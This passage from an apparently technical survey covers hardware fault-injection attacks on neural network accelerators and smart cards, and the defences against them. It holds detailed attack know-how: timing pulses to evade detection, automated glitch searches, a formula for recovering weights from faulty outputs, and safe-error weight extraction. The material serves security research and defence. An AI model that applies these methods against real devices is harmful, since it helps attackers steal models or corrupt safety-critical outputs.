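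In Javaheripi and Koushanfar's tests, checking between one and five layers was enough to detect all 50 attacks on each of six networks. But the attacks didn't try to avoid the checked layers, even though the researchers assume that the attacker knows which ones they are. Such an attacker could flip bits in the other layers. Hashing every layer would detect those flips, but each step of the hash depends on the previous one, so it runs slowly on parallel hardware. At one weight per cycle and 1 gigahertz, hashing a layer with 16.8 million weights would take about 17 milliseconds.

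*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) stores each weight as a longer codeword so that changing a weight takes more bit flips. In ordinary 4-bit format, −1 is 1111 and 7 is 0111, so one flip turns −1 into 7. In the paper's 7-bit code, the codewords for −1 and 7 differ in all seven bits. The team translated the weight changes from attacks on unprotected networks into the new code and calculated that the attacks would need, on average, 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips with 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many with 8-bit weights. An attacker who designed the attack for the code could look for changes that take fewer flips, since some 7-bit codewords differ in only three bits.

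Counting flips is also a poor way to judge protection against pulses, which can change many bits at once. In the memory-chip experiments by Breier and colleagues, many damaged bytes became all ones or nearly all ones. In the 7-bit code, all ones is the valid codeword for −8, the largest weight in magnitude, so the decoder would accept it. A designer could avoid this by inverting a fixed set of bits in every codeword before storing it, with the set chosen so that neither all ones nor all zeros is valid. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding the weights only occasionally to save time, because Rowhammer takes seconds to flip enough bits. However, a glitch or pulse can do its damage between two checks.

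### Watching activations for signs of damage

The performance-monitor method in *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for the effects of damaged weights instead of checking the weights themselves. Counters in the accelerator record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations near zero and how widely the values vary. A small neural network compares these statistics with those from normal runs and raises an alarm if they look abnormal.

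The method was best at detecting flips that changed the weights most. With floating-point weights, it caught 95% to 98% of attacks on exponent bits but only 70% to 75% of those on fraction bits. It missed about 9% of single random flips. False alarms are a bigger obstacle, with a rate of 2.9% to 4.2% in tests with one to eight random flips. If the same rate applied to every picture, a camera taking 30 pictures per second would trigger about one false alarm a second.

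The overhead percentages also depend on an estimate of the accelerator's area. Rahaman and colleagues produced a circuit design for the monitor in a 28-nanometre process, but they estimated the accelerator's area by scaling figures from an older chip, Eyeriss. The detection rates come from three larger classifiers running in software on a GPU, while the area and energy figures are for a much smaller network that would replace them on the chip and may detect less.

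They argue that the overhead of error correction becomes large against stronger attacks, because correcting *t* flips in an *n*-bit word takes about *t* log₂ *n* check bits. For 64 bits of data, that is about 7 check bits for one flip and 28 for four. Their monitor has the same overhead however many bits flip. But an authentication tag's overhead is also constant, and the tag catches changes to low-order bits as well.

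| Scheme | Attacker in the threat model | Coverage | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RADAR* | Knows the weights but not the secret key, can't change on-chip data | 9.6 of 10 flips on ResNet-18 | 5.6 kilobytes, 1.8% more time in simulation |
| *HASHTAG* | Knows the weights and checked layers but not the reading order | All attacks in the tests, no false alarms | Up to 1.3 kilobytes, under 1% more time on an embedded GPU |
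| *DeepNcode* | Can flip any stored bit but can't change the decoder | 6.6 to 12.4 times as many flips needed on average | 50% to 125% more memory; decoding takes 37% as long as one run |
| *BARE-AI* | Knows the design but can't change the monitor | Up to 98% for vision models, 74% to 95% for language models | Under 4% area, under 3% energy, about 10% more time |

For weights in external memory, authentication tags on large blocks give a much stronger guarantee than any of these schemes and can add well under 1% to storage. These lighter checks make more sense on existing devices that lack a fast cipher circuit.

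### Faults after the memory check

A memory check can't detect a fault inside the multiply-accumulate array. If a unit receives the correct weight 3 and the correct input 4 but outputs 13, every tag in memory is still valid. *BARE-AI* might detect such a fault if the fault changed the activation statistics enough, but its tests covered only flipped weights.

Data can also change on the way from memory, as in the laser attack by Dumont and colleagues, so the chip has to verify the copy it will use. If that copy stays in an on-chip buffer for hours, the buffer needs an error-correcting code or regular checks. Tags should also cover the compiled program, since damaged instructions may have caused the collapses on the Intel stick.

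Row sums can protect the weights from memory through the multiplication if the owner computes the sums before loading the model and protects them with a tag. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the sums take about 10 kilobytes, compared with 16.8 megabytes for the weights. If an attacker can choose the errors, the chip should replace the plain sums with sums weighted by secret random coefficients, as in Freivalds' check.

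## A fabricated accelerator with fault detection, and what its tests show

Most of the accelerator defences described so far exist only as simulations, chip layouts or programs on existing hardware. The main exception is a 28-nanometre chip that Maji and colleagues at MIT and Northeastern University presented in 2023. They called it the first fabricated neural network accelerator with built-in fault detection, and Maji made the same claim that year in a doctoral thesis, *Energy-Efficient Security Solutions for Next-Generation Embedded Systems*. Three years later, no other team appears to have published fault-injection tests of a fabricated accelerator with its own fault detection.

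### A thumbprint check on a smart card

The team designed the chip for a smart card that recognises its owner's thumbprint. The user presses a thumb on the card reader, which extracts features from the print and sends them to the card. The accelerator on the card reads the network's weights from external memory, runs the network on the features and accepts or rejects the user. It has 16 processing elements, runs fully connected and convolutional networks, and uses 8-bit weights and activations.

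The attacker knows the system in detail and has practised on it. They corrupt the weights, features or arithmetic to try to make the card accept a stranger or refuse its owner. In 2023 the team considered only electromagnetic pulses, which work on contact and contactless cards without opening the package. It left out voltage and clock glitches because they require direct access to the hardware. This is surprising for a contact card, which takes its power and clock from the reader. The team later added clock glitches to its tests.

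### Parity bits under encryption

The chip checks weights with parity bits, which an attacker can normally evade by flipping two bits of the same weight. Encryption closes that gap. The owner prepares the weights and the chip checks them as follows:

1. The owner replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, so that the weight contains an even number of ones. For example, 91 is 01011011 in binary, with five ones, so it becomes 90, or 01011010.
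2. The owner arranges 64 weights in a table with one column per weight and one row per bit position. This gives eight rows of 64 bits. The first row holds the top bits of all 64 weights, and the last row holds their parity bits.
3. The owner encrypts each row with Craft, a lightweight cipher that works on 64 bits at a time. The memory address also affects the encryption, so an attacker can't move a row elsewhere.
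4. The chip decrypts the rows as it loads them and checks the parity of all 64 weights. If even one check fails, it rejects the block.

Changing any bit of an encrypted row scrambles the whole row after decryption, so each of its 64 weights has about a one-in-two chance of failing its check. Maji and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that a changed row passes all 64 checks at 0.5^64, or about 1 in 2 × 10^19.

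A change to a single row is always detected. Two different encrypted rows never decrypt to the same row, so at least one weight ends up with exactly one wrong bit and fails its parity check. To escape detection, an attacker has to change at least two rows, and both must decrypt with errors in exactly the same columns. The 0.5^64 estimate applies to that case.

The order of the bits matters. If the owner encrypted eight whole weights at a time instead of one bit from each of 64 weights, a changed block would scramble only those eight weights and pass the check 1 time in 256. Counter-mode encryption wouldn't work because an attacker could still flip two chosen bits of the same weight.

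The paper gives the block size as 0.5 kB, but 64 weights of 8 bits are 512 bits, or 64 bytes. The paper's comparison with a 64-bit authentication tag confirms the smaller figure, because the stated overhead of 12.5% is correct only for a 512-bit block. The encrypted parity bits protect the block about as well as such a tag and use no extra memory except for padding at the end of the model.

In exchange, each weight loses one bit of precision. The thumbprint network lost almost no accuracy, but it uses 8-bit weights. A 4-bit weight would go from sixteen possible values to eight, which could reduce accuracy more.

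The chip checks the thumbprint features the same way, so the thumbprint reader has to encrypt them first. Maji and colleagues don't describe a version number for this data, so an attacker could replay the encrypted features of a genuine thumbprint if the key and address stay the same.

*SANAI* (2026), a later design tested in simulation, also embeds key-dependent parity in the weights, but its detection rate depends on which bit flips. One version caught every flip in the second-highest bit and half of those in the third-highest, but missed flips in the top bit, which usually do the most damage. A different setting caught flips in the top bit but cut detection at the second-highest bit to 52%. The encrypted parity on the MIT and Northeastern chip has no such weak bit position.

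### The cipher as a fault sensor

Encrypted parity protects weights only until they reach the arithmetic circuits. To detect faults during the computation, the chip runs the same cipher circuit alongside the network and checks it for errors. The cipher carries a parity bit for every four bits of its internal state, and a mismatch triggers an alarm. The cipher, Craft, was designed to make this kind of check efficient.

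*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by three of the chip's designers, describes another check. The cipher repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a value, which must eventually return to what it was at the start. Every step is reversible, so a single wrong bit in the state can't disappear along the way. The check also catches errors that the parity bits miss, such as two flipped bits in the same group of four.

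It is slower, though. Craft has 32 rounds, so encrypting and then decrypting takes 64 clock cycles at one round per cycle. The accelerator may have used a wrong sum by then, so the card should withhold its decision until the check is complete.

The sensor needs no second copy of the arithmetic and no separate checks for multiplication and activation functions. It is made entirely of ordinary logic gates, so a designer can move it to another manufacturing process without redesigning an analogue circuit. In one demonstration, a fault in the first neuron of the unprotected network spread to the second and led to a wrong decision. With protection on, the alarm stopped the computation before the second neuron ran.

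### When a fault misses the cipher

If a multiply-accumulate unit computes 3 × 4 as 13, the error doesn't affect the cipher, so the alarm goes off only if the same disturbance also disrupted the cipher. Maji and colleagues consider this likely for a coarse pulse, which is a reasonable assumption for a small chip under a 4-millimetre probe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the sensor can't detect a precise fault that affects the arithmetic but not the cipher.

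A laser or a finer electromagnetic coil could cause such a fault. On a larger chip, even the team's test coil might be precise enough. It covers about 12.6 square millimetres, or 1.6% of an 800-square-millimetre die, so a single cipher in one corner would be of little use for detecting a pulse in the opposite corner.

A disturbance can also reach the cipher without corrupting it. At 200 megahertz, the chip's top speed, a clock cycle lasts 5 nanoseconds. Maji and colleagues don't give the delay of the slowest path through a multiply-accumulate unit or through the cipher. If they were 4.5 and 2.5 nanoseconds, a glitch that shortened one cycle to 4 nanoseconds would corrupt the sum but not the cipher. A designer could make the cipher fail first, as Intel's replica circuit does, by doing two cipher rounds per cycle or adding delay to the cipher.

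Finally, the sensor runs while the network computes, so it could miss pulses that strike while the device is idle, as some of the pulses fired at the Intel stick did. An accelerator that keeps decrypted weights in a buffer could recheck their parity before each run, but because those weights are no longer encrypted, the check would miss two flips in the same weight.

### Test results and costs

The team first switched off the protections and searched the chip for the position where pulses did the most damage. It then switched them back on and attacked the weights, the input and the computation 100,000 times each, and the chip detected every error. Among the model's values, the team mainly targeted the biases, because errors in them affected accuracy most.

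Maji, Lee and colleagues' March 2024 journal article on the chip, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, adds clock glitches to the threat model. Lee and colleagues report that the sensor detected all 3 million glitches. This suggests that the arithmetic does not often fail before the cipher, because if it did, some glitches should have gone undetected.

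| Target | Attempts | Missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 100,000 | 0 | 0.003% |
| Input | 100,000 | 0 | 0.003% |
| Computation, electromagnetic pulses | 100,000 | 0 | 0.003% |
| Computation, clock glitches | 3 million | 0 | 0.0001% |

The protections add 5.9% to the chip's area. At 0.60 volts and 25 megahertz, they raise the energy per multiply-accumulate by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules. Energy probably rises much more than area because a cipher changes about half its bits in every round, while much of an accelerator's area is memory that is idle most of the time.

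These percentages depend on how many units share one cipher. If all 16 processing elements complete one multiply-accumulate per cycle, the extra 0.51 picojoules per operation add up to about 8 picojoules per cycle. A large array with one cipher for every 256 units would spread that energy over 16 times as many units, reducing the energy overhead to about 2.3%. But each cipher would then have to detect faults across a larger area. The weights also have to pass through a cipher, so an accelerator with fast memory needs enough ciphers to keep up with it, regardless of how many are needed for fault detection.

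### What 100% detection means

The miss rates in the table are calculated from the chance of seeing no misses. If each attempt independently had a chance *p* of escaping detection, the chance of no misses in 100,000 attempts would be (1 − *p*)^100,000, which is 5% when *p* is 0.003%. A higher miss rate would probably have produced at least one miss. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same rate as the full calculation.

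A miss rate of 0.003% could still matter. An attacker who makes ten attempts a second would get one undetected fault about every 56 minutes, unless the card locks itself after a few alarms.

The larger problem is that the calculation applies only to attempts with the same probe in the same position as in the test. Suppose a coil can be placed at 1,000 positions on a chip, and at ten of them it corrupts the arithmetic without disturbing the cipher. A test at one of the other 990 positions would detect every fault, whether it used a thousand pulses or a billion. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of positions allow undetected faults, a team would have to test about 300 randomly chosen positions thoroughly and find none that do.

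The team carefully chose the position where the unprotected network was most vulnerable. An attacker facing the protected chip would look for a position where the network fails but the cipher doesn't, which may be elsewhere. A strong pulse near the middle of the chip might do the most damage to the network and also be the easiest to detect.

Maji and colleagues also don't say how many chips they tested, or whether they corrupted the weights and input with pulses or by changing the data directly. They give no false-alarm rate, which an owner would want to know before letting the card lock itself.

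### How laboratories attack smart cards

Before a smart card can get a high-security certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, an independent laboratory looks for the best attack it can find and rates how hard that attack is. Reporting a detection rate is not enough. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the points system for this rating. Testing a new chip from scratch takes about three person-months.

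The laboratory scores an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, number of samples and equipment it needs. It scores developing the attack separately from repeating it on another card with written instructions, then adds the two scores. The product's rating depends on the easiest successful attack, which must score at least 31 points for the highest level.

The table applies the system to a hypothetical attack in which a fine coil disturbs a card's accelerator but not its cipher. The levels of effort are assumptions.

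| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples of the chip | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Electromagnetic workstation: 3 | Electromagnetic workstation: 4 |
| Special test samples | Available under a confidentiality agreement: 2 | Not allowed |
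| Total | 13 | 9 |

The attack's score of 22 points would put the card at only the second-lowest of four levels, whatever the detection rate elsewhere on the chip. The card's reaction to an alarm could raise the score. If cards destroyed themselves so often that each phase of the attack took more than 100 samples, the attack would score 9 more points, just enough to put the card at the highest level.

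The special test samples in the table are chips on which the laboratory can run its own programs and bypass some defences. The laboratory can use them to find weak spots quickly without destroying the chip, much as Maji and colleagues did when they switched off their protections. But ENISA notes that the laboratory still has to choose and optimise the best spot on the final product. The published tests of the accelerator omit this step. Laboratories also look for gaps in what a sensor covers and when it operates. They don't need a reliable fault, because one useful result in 100 attempts can be enough for an attack.

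This approach has its own weaknesses, because the score depends on the laboratory's skill and on judgements about how long an attack would take, which the developer can dispute. Güneysu's 2025 conference keynote, *Fault Injections in System Design and Verification*, describes evaluation laboratories whose results differ from the developer's, and engineers who add triplicated circuits mainly to collect enough points.

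### Formal verification

Mathematical checking can cover faults that injection tests miss. Güneysu describes a model in which the designer specifies how many faults can occur at once, what each one does to a logic gate and which parts of the circuit it can affect. A fault might, for example, force a gate's output to 0 or turn an AND gate into an OR gate. Tools such as FIVER and VERICA then check whether the circuit detects or corrects every fault the model allows.

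The method would immediately find a failure in the computation on the MIT and Northeastern chip. A single-fault model allows a wrong bit in a multiplier with no error anywhere else, which the cipher can't detect but a matrix checksum would. However, the model doesn't include distance or voltage, so it doesn't account for the cipher's ability to catch a broad pulse that corrupts hundreds of sums at once. A designer needs both kinds of test because they measure different things.

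Checking a whole accelerator this way isn't feasible. A circuit with a million gates has about 5 × 10^11 pairs of gates and 1.7 × 10^17 groups of three. At a million cases a second, trying every pair would take about six days and every group of three more than 5,000 years, and that covers only one input and one moment for the faults to occur. Verification tools avoid some of this work, but Güneysu still calls an exhaustive check of all fault combinations in larger circuits impossible. It makes more sense to verify the small parts that everything else depends on, such as the alarm logic and the circuit that compares checksums. Because an accelerator repeats the same units, a designer can also verify one multiply-accumulate unit with its checker and then prove that the connections between units preserve the protection.

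Even small circuits can contain mistakes that a systematic check would find. In *Picking up the Fallen Mask*, Toprakhisar, Nikova and Nikov broke a published AES defence called RS-Mask with single faults. One of its checks recomputed a result from the same input as the original computation, so a fault in that input made both results wrong in the same way. They blame this on the lack of standard methods for evaluating fault defences. For their replacement, they calculated the detection rate for every possible input, fault location and fault value, which is practical when the input is a single byte.

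### Automated searches for faults

Physical tests are getting faster as software automates the search for good glitch settings. In 2026 the test-equipment maker Keysight described a tool that adjusts the voltage, timing and length of each glitch based on the results of earlier ones. Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) tried it in *GlitchLab* on three microcontroller boards of the same type, targeting an AES encryption, a password check and a simple loop.

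The password results show that a check can be vulnerable even after thousands of attempts to bypass it fail. Two established search methods never got the board to accept a wrong password in ten campaigns, with 5,000 attempts per method in each campaign. GlitchLab's faster method typically succeeded after 698 attempts, in 34 seconds. A random search produced the fault in fewer than 0.01% of attempts, while GlitchLab's other method, which concentrates on settings that have worked before, produced it in 3.4%.

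The comparison is not quite fair, because GlitchLab's methods searched a 40-nanosecond window around the password check and the others searched 1,474 nanoseconds. That alone could account for a factor of about 37. But a real attacker would narrow the window too. Hossain and colleagues did so using knowledge of the program or measurements of the board's power use. Ranking the candidate moments with a language model cut the attempts needed to find the right window for AES from 129 to 18 in one case and from 205 to 84 in another.

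Accelerators also reveal their timing. *From Glitches to Leaks*, a 2026 ICMC talk, describes using a commercial neural processor's electromagnetic emissions to tell the phases of a computation apart. The speakers then timed faults to make the processor detect objects that weren't there or miss ones that were, while the device kept running normally.

Hossain and colleagues recommend separately reporting how long it took to find the first fault, how often the tester could repeat it, and how wide a range of settings caused it. In their tests, the method that found faults fastest was not the one that repeated them most reliably. A single coverage figure, such as 100%, shows none of these results.

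If an accelerator has a built-in sensor, a tester should search for faults that produce wrong answers without raising an alarm. GlitchLab already sorts results into five classes, so the tester could add a class for faults the sensor caught and use the classes to guide the search towards faults it misses. The tool has so far been used only with voltage glitches on one type of microcontroller, and for an electromagnetic attack the tester would also have to search over coil positions.

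Without such guidance, the number of attempts grows quickly. Moving a coil in half-millimetre steps over an 8 by 8 millimetre die like the Intel stick's gives 256 positions, and trying 20 pulse strengths at 100 moments in the computation for each position gives 512,000 settings. At ten attempts a second, roughly the pace of GlitchLab's AES tests, firing 100 pulses at each setting would take 59 days for just one coil and one network.

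## What the chip does after it detects a fault

A chip that has detected a fault still has to keep the faulty result from doing harm. A smart card can stop working, because its issuer would rather replace a disabled card than expose the key. Stopping has much worse consequences for an accelerator that helps steer a car or shares a job with thousands of other chips.

### How smart cards respond

The mildest response is to withhold the output and return an error code. A card can also reset itself, which clears faulty values from its registers. Neither response stops the attacker from trying again, so a card may count its alarms and, after a certain number, erase its keys or permanently disable itself.

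*SIFA* (Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues, 2018) explains why counting alarms is difficult. The count has to survive a loss of power, so the card writes it to permanent memory. That write takes time and changes the card's power consumption, so an attacker who monitors the power can see the write begin and cut the supply before the card has recorded the alarm. A card could instead record each attempt in advance and clear the record after a correct run, but this adds two slow memory writes to every operation. A contactless card also draws its power from the reader's electromagnetic field, so a poor connection could cause enough false alarms to disable an honest customer's card.

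Withholding the output also depends on a check that an attacker can target. *Infective Computation and Dummy Rounds* (Gierlichs, Schmidt and Tunstall) cites an experiment in which researchers disturbed a cryptographic computation with one fault and defeated the check with another. Repeating the check didn't stop a later team, which got past two checks with three faults in total. The decision to withhold the output often depends on a single bit, such as the processor flag that records whether two values were equal.

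The attacker has to inject the faults in quick succession, which some equipment cannot do. Hommes and colleagues worked out that two sharp pulses within 400 nanoseconds would defeat the randomised copying routine they had tested. Their own pulse generator needed at least 800 nanoseconds to return to full strength, but they note that another commercial model can fire pulses 10 nanoseconds apart.

### Infective computation

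Infective computation removes the yes-or-no check. The card always returns a result, but any fault scrambles it. Baksi, Saha and Sarkar (2020), in *To infect or not to infect*, describe a common form of the method with the formula

output = C ⊕ T(R, D).

*C* is the result of one run, *D* is the difference between two runs, *R* is a new random number for each encryption, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The function *T* must return zero whenever *D* is zero, whatever *R* is. For any other *D*, its output must look random.

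The simplest choice for *T* is to multiply *R* by *D* using finite-field arithmetic on bit strings. As with ordinary numbers, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. In the four-bit example below, multiplying by 0010 moves the bits of *R* one place to the left.

| Case | First run *C* | Second run | *D* | *R* | *R·D* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1011 | 1011 | 0000 | 0110 | 0000 | 1011 |
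| Fault in the first run | 1001 | 1011 | 0010 | 0110 | 1100 | 0101 |
| Same fault, new *R* | 1001 | 1011 | 0010 | 0011 | 0110 | 1111 |

Differential fault analysis needs the faulty result, 1001, but the attacker sees only 0101 or 1111. The card must never use 0000 or 0001 for *R*, because it would then release the first or second run's result, respectively, and either could be faulty.

An attacker no longer has a single decision to reverse but can still interfere with the scrambling. A 32-bit processor needs four XOR instructions to scramble a 128-bit result, and skipping one of them exposes a quarter of the faulty output.

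The method also takes more time than an ordinary comparison. On an 8-bit microcontroller, Baksi and colleagues found that the full 128-bit multiplication took 2.28 times as long as an AES encryption, not counting the two encryptions that produce *C* and *D*. They proposed a faster *T* that encrypts zero and *D* with *R* as the key, then XORs the results. This took 1.65 times as long as one encryption, or 0.64 times as long with AES shortened to four rounds.

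### Broken schemes

Infective computation has a poor record. *Fault Analysis of Infective AES Computations* (Battistello and Giraud, 2013) lists four schemes for public-key cryptography published between 2001 and 2010. Published attacks broke each of them within five years. The paper also breaks the two schemes that existed at the time for ciphers such as AES, both from 2012, and concludes that "no original proposal has survived".

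One of those two schemes used the multiplication above. To save hardware, its designers suggested replacing the 128-bit multiplication with sixteen single-byte multiplications. The four-bit example shows why this fails. *R* can take 14 values, so repeating the same fault produces 14 of the 16 possible outputs. The missing values are 1001 and 1011, and the attacker knows that 1011 is the correct result, so 1001 must be the faulty one. For a byte, 254 of the 256 values appear, and seeing them all takes about 1,550 repetitions on average. The same attack on the full 128-bit multiplication would take too many repetitions to be practical, and Baksi and colleagues knew of no successful attack on that version.

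The other scheme, by Gierlichs and colleagues, mixes the real rounds of a cipher with repeated rounds and dummy rounds. A dummy round processes a secret number with a key chosen to leave it unchanged. A fault alters that number, and the change spreads into the real data. Another team published a repaired version in 2014. *Fault Tolerant Infective Countermeasure for AES* (Patranabis, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2015) proved this version secure against differential fault analysis, but only if the attacker never skips an instruction or changes the order of the program. Later attacks broke the scheme by skipping or altering instructions. Baksi and colleagues argued that the 2014 design wasn't infective. By their count, about three infective schemes for ciphers remained unbroken by differential fault analysis in 2020.

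*Countermeasures Against High-Order Fault-Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (Rauzy and Guilley, 2014) proves that designers can convert a checking defence for RSA into an infective one, and vice versa. A checking defence tests whether two numbers *a* and *b* are equal modulo *m* and returns an error if they aren't. The infective version computes *c* = *a* − *b* + 1 modulo *m* and releases *S^c* instead of the signature *S*. If *a* and *b* are equal, *c* is 1 and the signature doesn't change.

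In the earlier RSA example with *N* = 143, the faulty signature 139 revealed the secret prime 13. If *c* is 3, the card releases 139³ mod 143 = 79 instead, and the same calculation reveals nothing. But an attacker who guesses that *c* is 3 can adapt the attack. Raising 79 to the public exponent 7 gives 40, and raising the message, 9, to the power 3 gives 14. The difference is 26, whose greatest common divisor with 143 is again 13. *c* must therefore have too many possible values to search. A fault that forces *c* to 1 has the same effect as skipping the original test, so replacing the test doesn't by itself remove the weak point.

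### Faults that leave the output correct

Neither withholding nor infection changes the output if the fault has no effect. Dobraunig and colleagues showed that attackers can recover a key from these correct outputs alone, in what they call a statistical ineffective fault attack.

One fault they simulated turns each 1 in a byte into a 0 half the time and leaves every 0 alone. A byte of eight zeros always survives, but a byte of eight ones survives only once in 256 attempts. Overall, the byte stays unchanged about 10% of the time. Among those runs, eight zeros turn up 3.9% of the time instead of the normal 0.39%, and eight ones only 0.015% of the time. The attacker uses this imbalance as follows:

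1. The attacker disturbs many encryptions and keeps the correct outputs. A card that withholds faulty outputs does this sorting for the attacker. If the card uses infection, the attacker compares each output with an undisturbed encryption of the same message.
2. The attacker guesses four bytes of the last round key and works backwards from each output to the byte that the fault targeted.
3. A wrong guess gives an almost even spread of values. The correct guess gives the imbalance, even if the attacker doesn't know in advance what it looks like.

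Dobraunig and colleagues used simple clock glitches for the attack. It worked against two software versions of AES and a hardware AES engine, all of which encrypted twice and compared the results. It also worked against the infective scheme from 2014. Baksi and colleagues point out that such attacks typically need thousands of faults, whereas differential fault analysis may need only one. A reliable alarm counter would help because the attack needs so many faults and, in the example, about 90% of the attempts cause a detectable error.

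A chip can also correct the fault and release the right result every time, which hides whether the fault had an effect. The chip must take the same amount of time whether or not it corrects anything, or the delay will reveal the correction. An accelerator's root of trust runs ordinary ciphers, so it needs the same protection.

### Scrambled answers from a neural network

No published neural network implementation appears to use infective computation, and neither *SNIFF* nor Hommes and colleagues list it as a defence. The most similar defence that Hommes and colleagues mention protects softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, by starting its running sum from a random value. Any judgement about whether infective computation would suit an accelerator must therefore be based on analysis rather than measurements.

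Scrambling a ciphertext is usually safe because the result decrypts to nonsense and nobody acts on it, whereas a scrambled class label is still a valid label. If infection replaces the scores of a ten-class network with random numbers, the highest score belongs to the wrong class about nine times out of ten, and the host computer cannot detect the error. Most of those results would satisfy an attacker who wants a car to misread a road sign. If the output is a steering angle, a random value could be even more dangerous than the one the attacker intended.

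Infection would also make harmless faults harmful. A fault that lowers the score for "cat" from 7.2 to 7.1 leaves the answer unchanged if "dog" scores 3.1. But the fault also makes *D* nonzero, so infection would scramble both scores and probably change the answer. An attacker could then use almost any fault, without having to find a sensitive part of the network.

The backdoor of Hommes and colleagues is a partial exception because infection would stop the attacker from choosing the class, though the answer would still usually be wrong.

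Infection could also scramble a correct answer when nobody is attacking. It responds to any difference between the two runs, and floating-point rounding can produce small differences if the runs add the same numbers in a different order.

### Recovering weights from faulty outputs

Infection is more promising against an attacker who wants to steal the weights. The attack in *SNIFF* targets networks whose developers took a public model and retrained only the last layer. The attacker knows the rest of the network, so they can calculate the inputs to that layer.

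To recover a weight *w*, the attacker runs the network once normally and once with a fault that flips the sign of *I·w*, where *I* is the known input to that weight. Let *z* be the normal probability of the class that the weight affects, and *z′* its probability after the fault. Breier and colleagues proved that

w = (1 / 2I) · ln[(1/z′ − 1) / (1/z − 1)].

Softmax computes *z* from the exponentials of the class scores, so 1/*z* − 1 is the sum of the other classes' exponentials divided by this class's exponential. Flipping the sign lowers this class's score by 2*Iw*, which multiplies 1/*z* − 1 by *e*^(2*Iw*), whatever the other classes' scores are.

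For example, let *I* = 2 and *w* = 0.5. Suppose this class's score has no other terms and the only other class has a score of 0. The normal score is 1, which gives *z* = 0.731. After the fault, the score is −1 and *z′* = 0.269. The two quantities are 0.368 and 2.718, and their ratio is 7.39. The natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, and dividing by 2*I* = 4 gives 0.5, the correct weight.

The attack takes one fault and two runs per weight. In the version of ResNet-50 that Breier and colleagues used, the last layer has 2,048 inputs and 10 classes, so the attacker needs 20,480 faults and 40,960 runs. In their tests, a copy with weights correct to two decimal places was as accurate as the original.

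If infection replaced *z′* with a random number, the formula would return a meaningless weight. But withholding the answer would also stop the attack, and it would alert the host. Infection has an advantage only if the attacker can also defeat the check. A designer could therefore send the host an alarm and also scramble the scores, so that an attacker who suppressed the alarm would still learn little about the weights from the scores. This would suit a car less well than a server that sells access to a valuable model, because the car would keep using the scrambled answer if the alarm were suppressed.

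An accelerator might not need a full second run to calculate *D*. For each score, it could multiply the mismatch in a matrix checksum by a different random number and add the product to the score. If the checksum is exact, a correct matrix multiplication would produce no mismatch, so the scores would stay unchanged. Any error that the checksum missed would also fail to scramble the scores.

A chip that hides its intermediate values with cryptography still needs to respond to faults. *FaultyGarble* describes an attack on a protocol that lets a customer's device run a network without revealing the weights to the customer. On the processor used, the codes for the instructions AND and XOR differ by one bit. When one input is 0, AND always returns 0, but XOR returns the other input, which is part of a weight. Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues flipped that bit with a laser on a 28-nanometre FPGA and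 extracted a weight from the last layer. They calculated that extracting a network with 100,480 weights would take 200,832 faults. A check for these faults would have to run on the device, which the attacker possesses in this case.

### What unchanged answers reveal about weights

Some attacks on weights don't use the faulty answer itself, because the attacker only has to observe whether the answer changed. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) studies microcontrollers that keep 8-bit weights in flash memory. As in the attack by Dumont and colleagues, a laser can force a chosen bit to 1 as the processor reads it. Forcing the top bit to 1 turns a weight of 5 into −123, which may change the answer, but it has no effect on a weight of −3, whose top bit is already 1.

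In simulations, about 1,500 specially chosen inputs were enough to recover at least 90% of the top bits of an image network. Hector and colleagues then trained a copy using these bits and 8% of the original training data, and its accuracy was nearly identical to the original's. The attacker must know the network's structure and have a similar device to practice on.

Infection wouldn't stop this attack, because a scrambled answer reveals that the bit changed just as clearly as a wrong answer does. Withholding the answer reveals it too.

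A network's tolerance of small errors makes the attack less reliable. Sometimes the bit changes but rounding hides the effect, and the attacker wrongly concludes that the bit was already 1. Hector and colleagues found the attack harder when the activations and final scores were also 8-bit numbers, so they had to choose their inputs carefully. But a check inside the chip could remove this protection, because duplicated sums would differ as soon as the changed weight affected one of them, even if the final answer stayed the same. An attacker who could observe the alarm would then learn more from it than from the answer.

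These results show that weight bits leak when the effect of a fault depends on the bit's original value. They don't show that every fault a network absorbs leaks information. A fault that disappears when an activation unit replaces negative numbers with zero might suggest that the original sum was negative, which would reveal something about a private input. Hector and colleagues didn't test this.

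Counting alarms should work well here because the attacker needs many faults. If half the top bits in a network of 100,000 weights are 0, testing each of these bits once would cause about 50,000 errors. A chip that detected these errors and erased its weights after 100 alarms would stop the attacker after about 200 weights.

### Retrying, falling back and shutting down

A retry is usually the most useful response for an owner who needs correct answers. The accelerator can recompute only the affected tile, the block of a matrix multiplication that the array handles at one time. For example, if a 256 by 256 array running at 1 gigahertz multiplies 256 rows of inputs by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, the layer has 256 tiles. Recomputing one tile takes about 0.26 microseconds if the array stays full, compared with about 66 for the whole layer.

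A short retry also gives the attacker less time to prepare another pulse. A tile that took 0.26 microseconds could finish before the pulse generator of Hommes and colleagues recovered, but a whole layer could not. The chip needs a limit on retries against a generator that fires every 10 nanoseconds, because otherwise it would never finish if the attacker disturbed every attempt. If the attacker disturbed half of all attempts, each tile would take two attempts on average.

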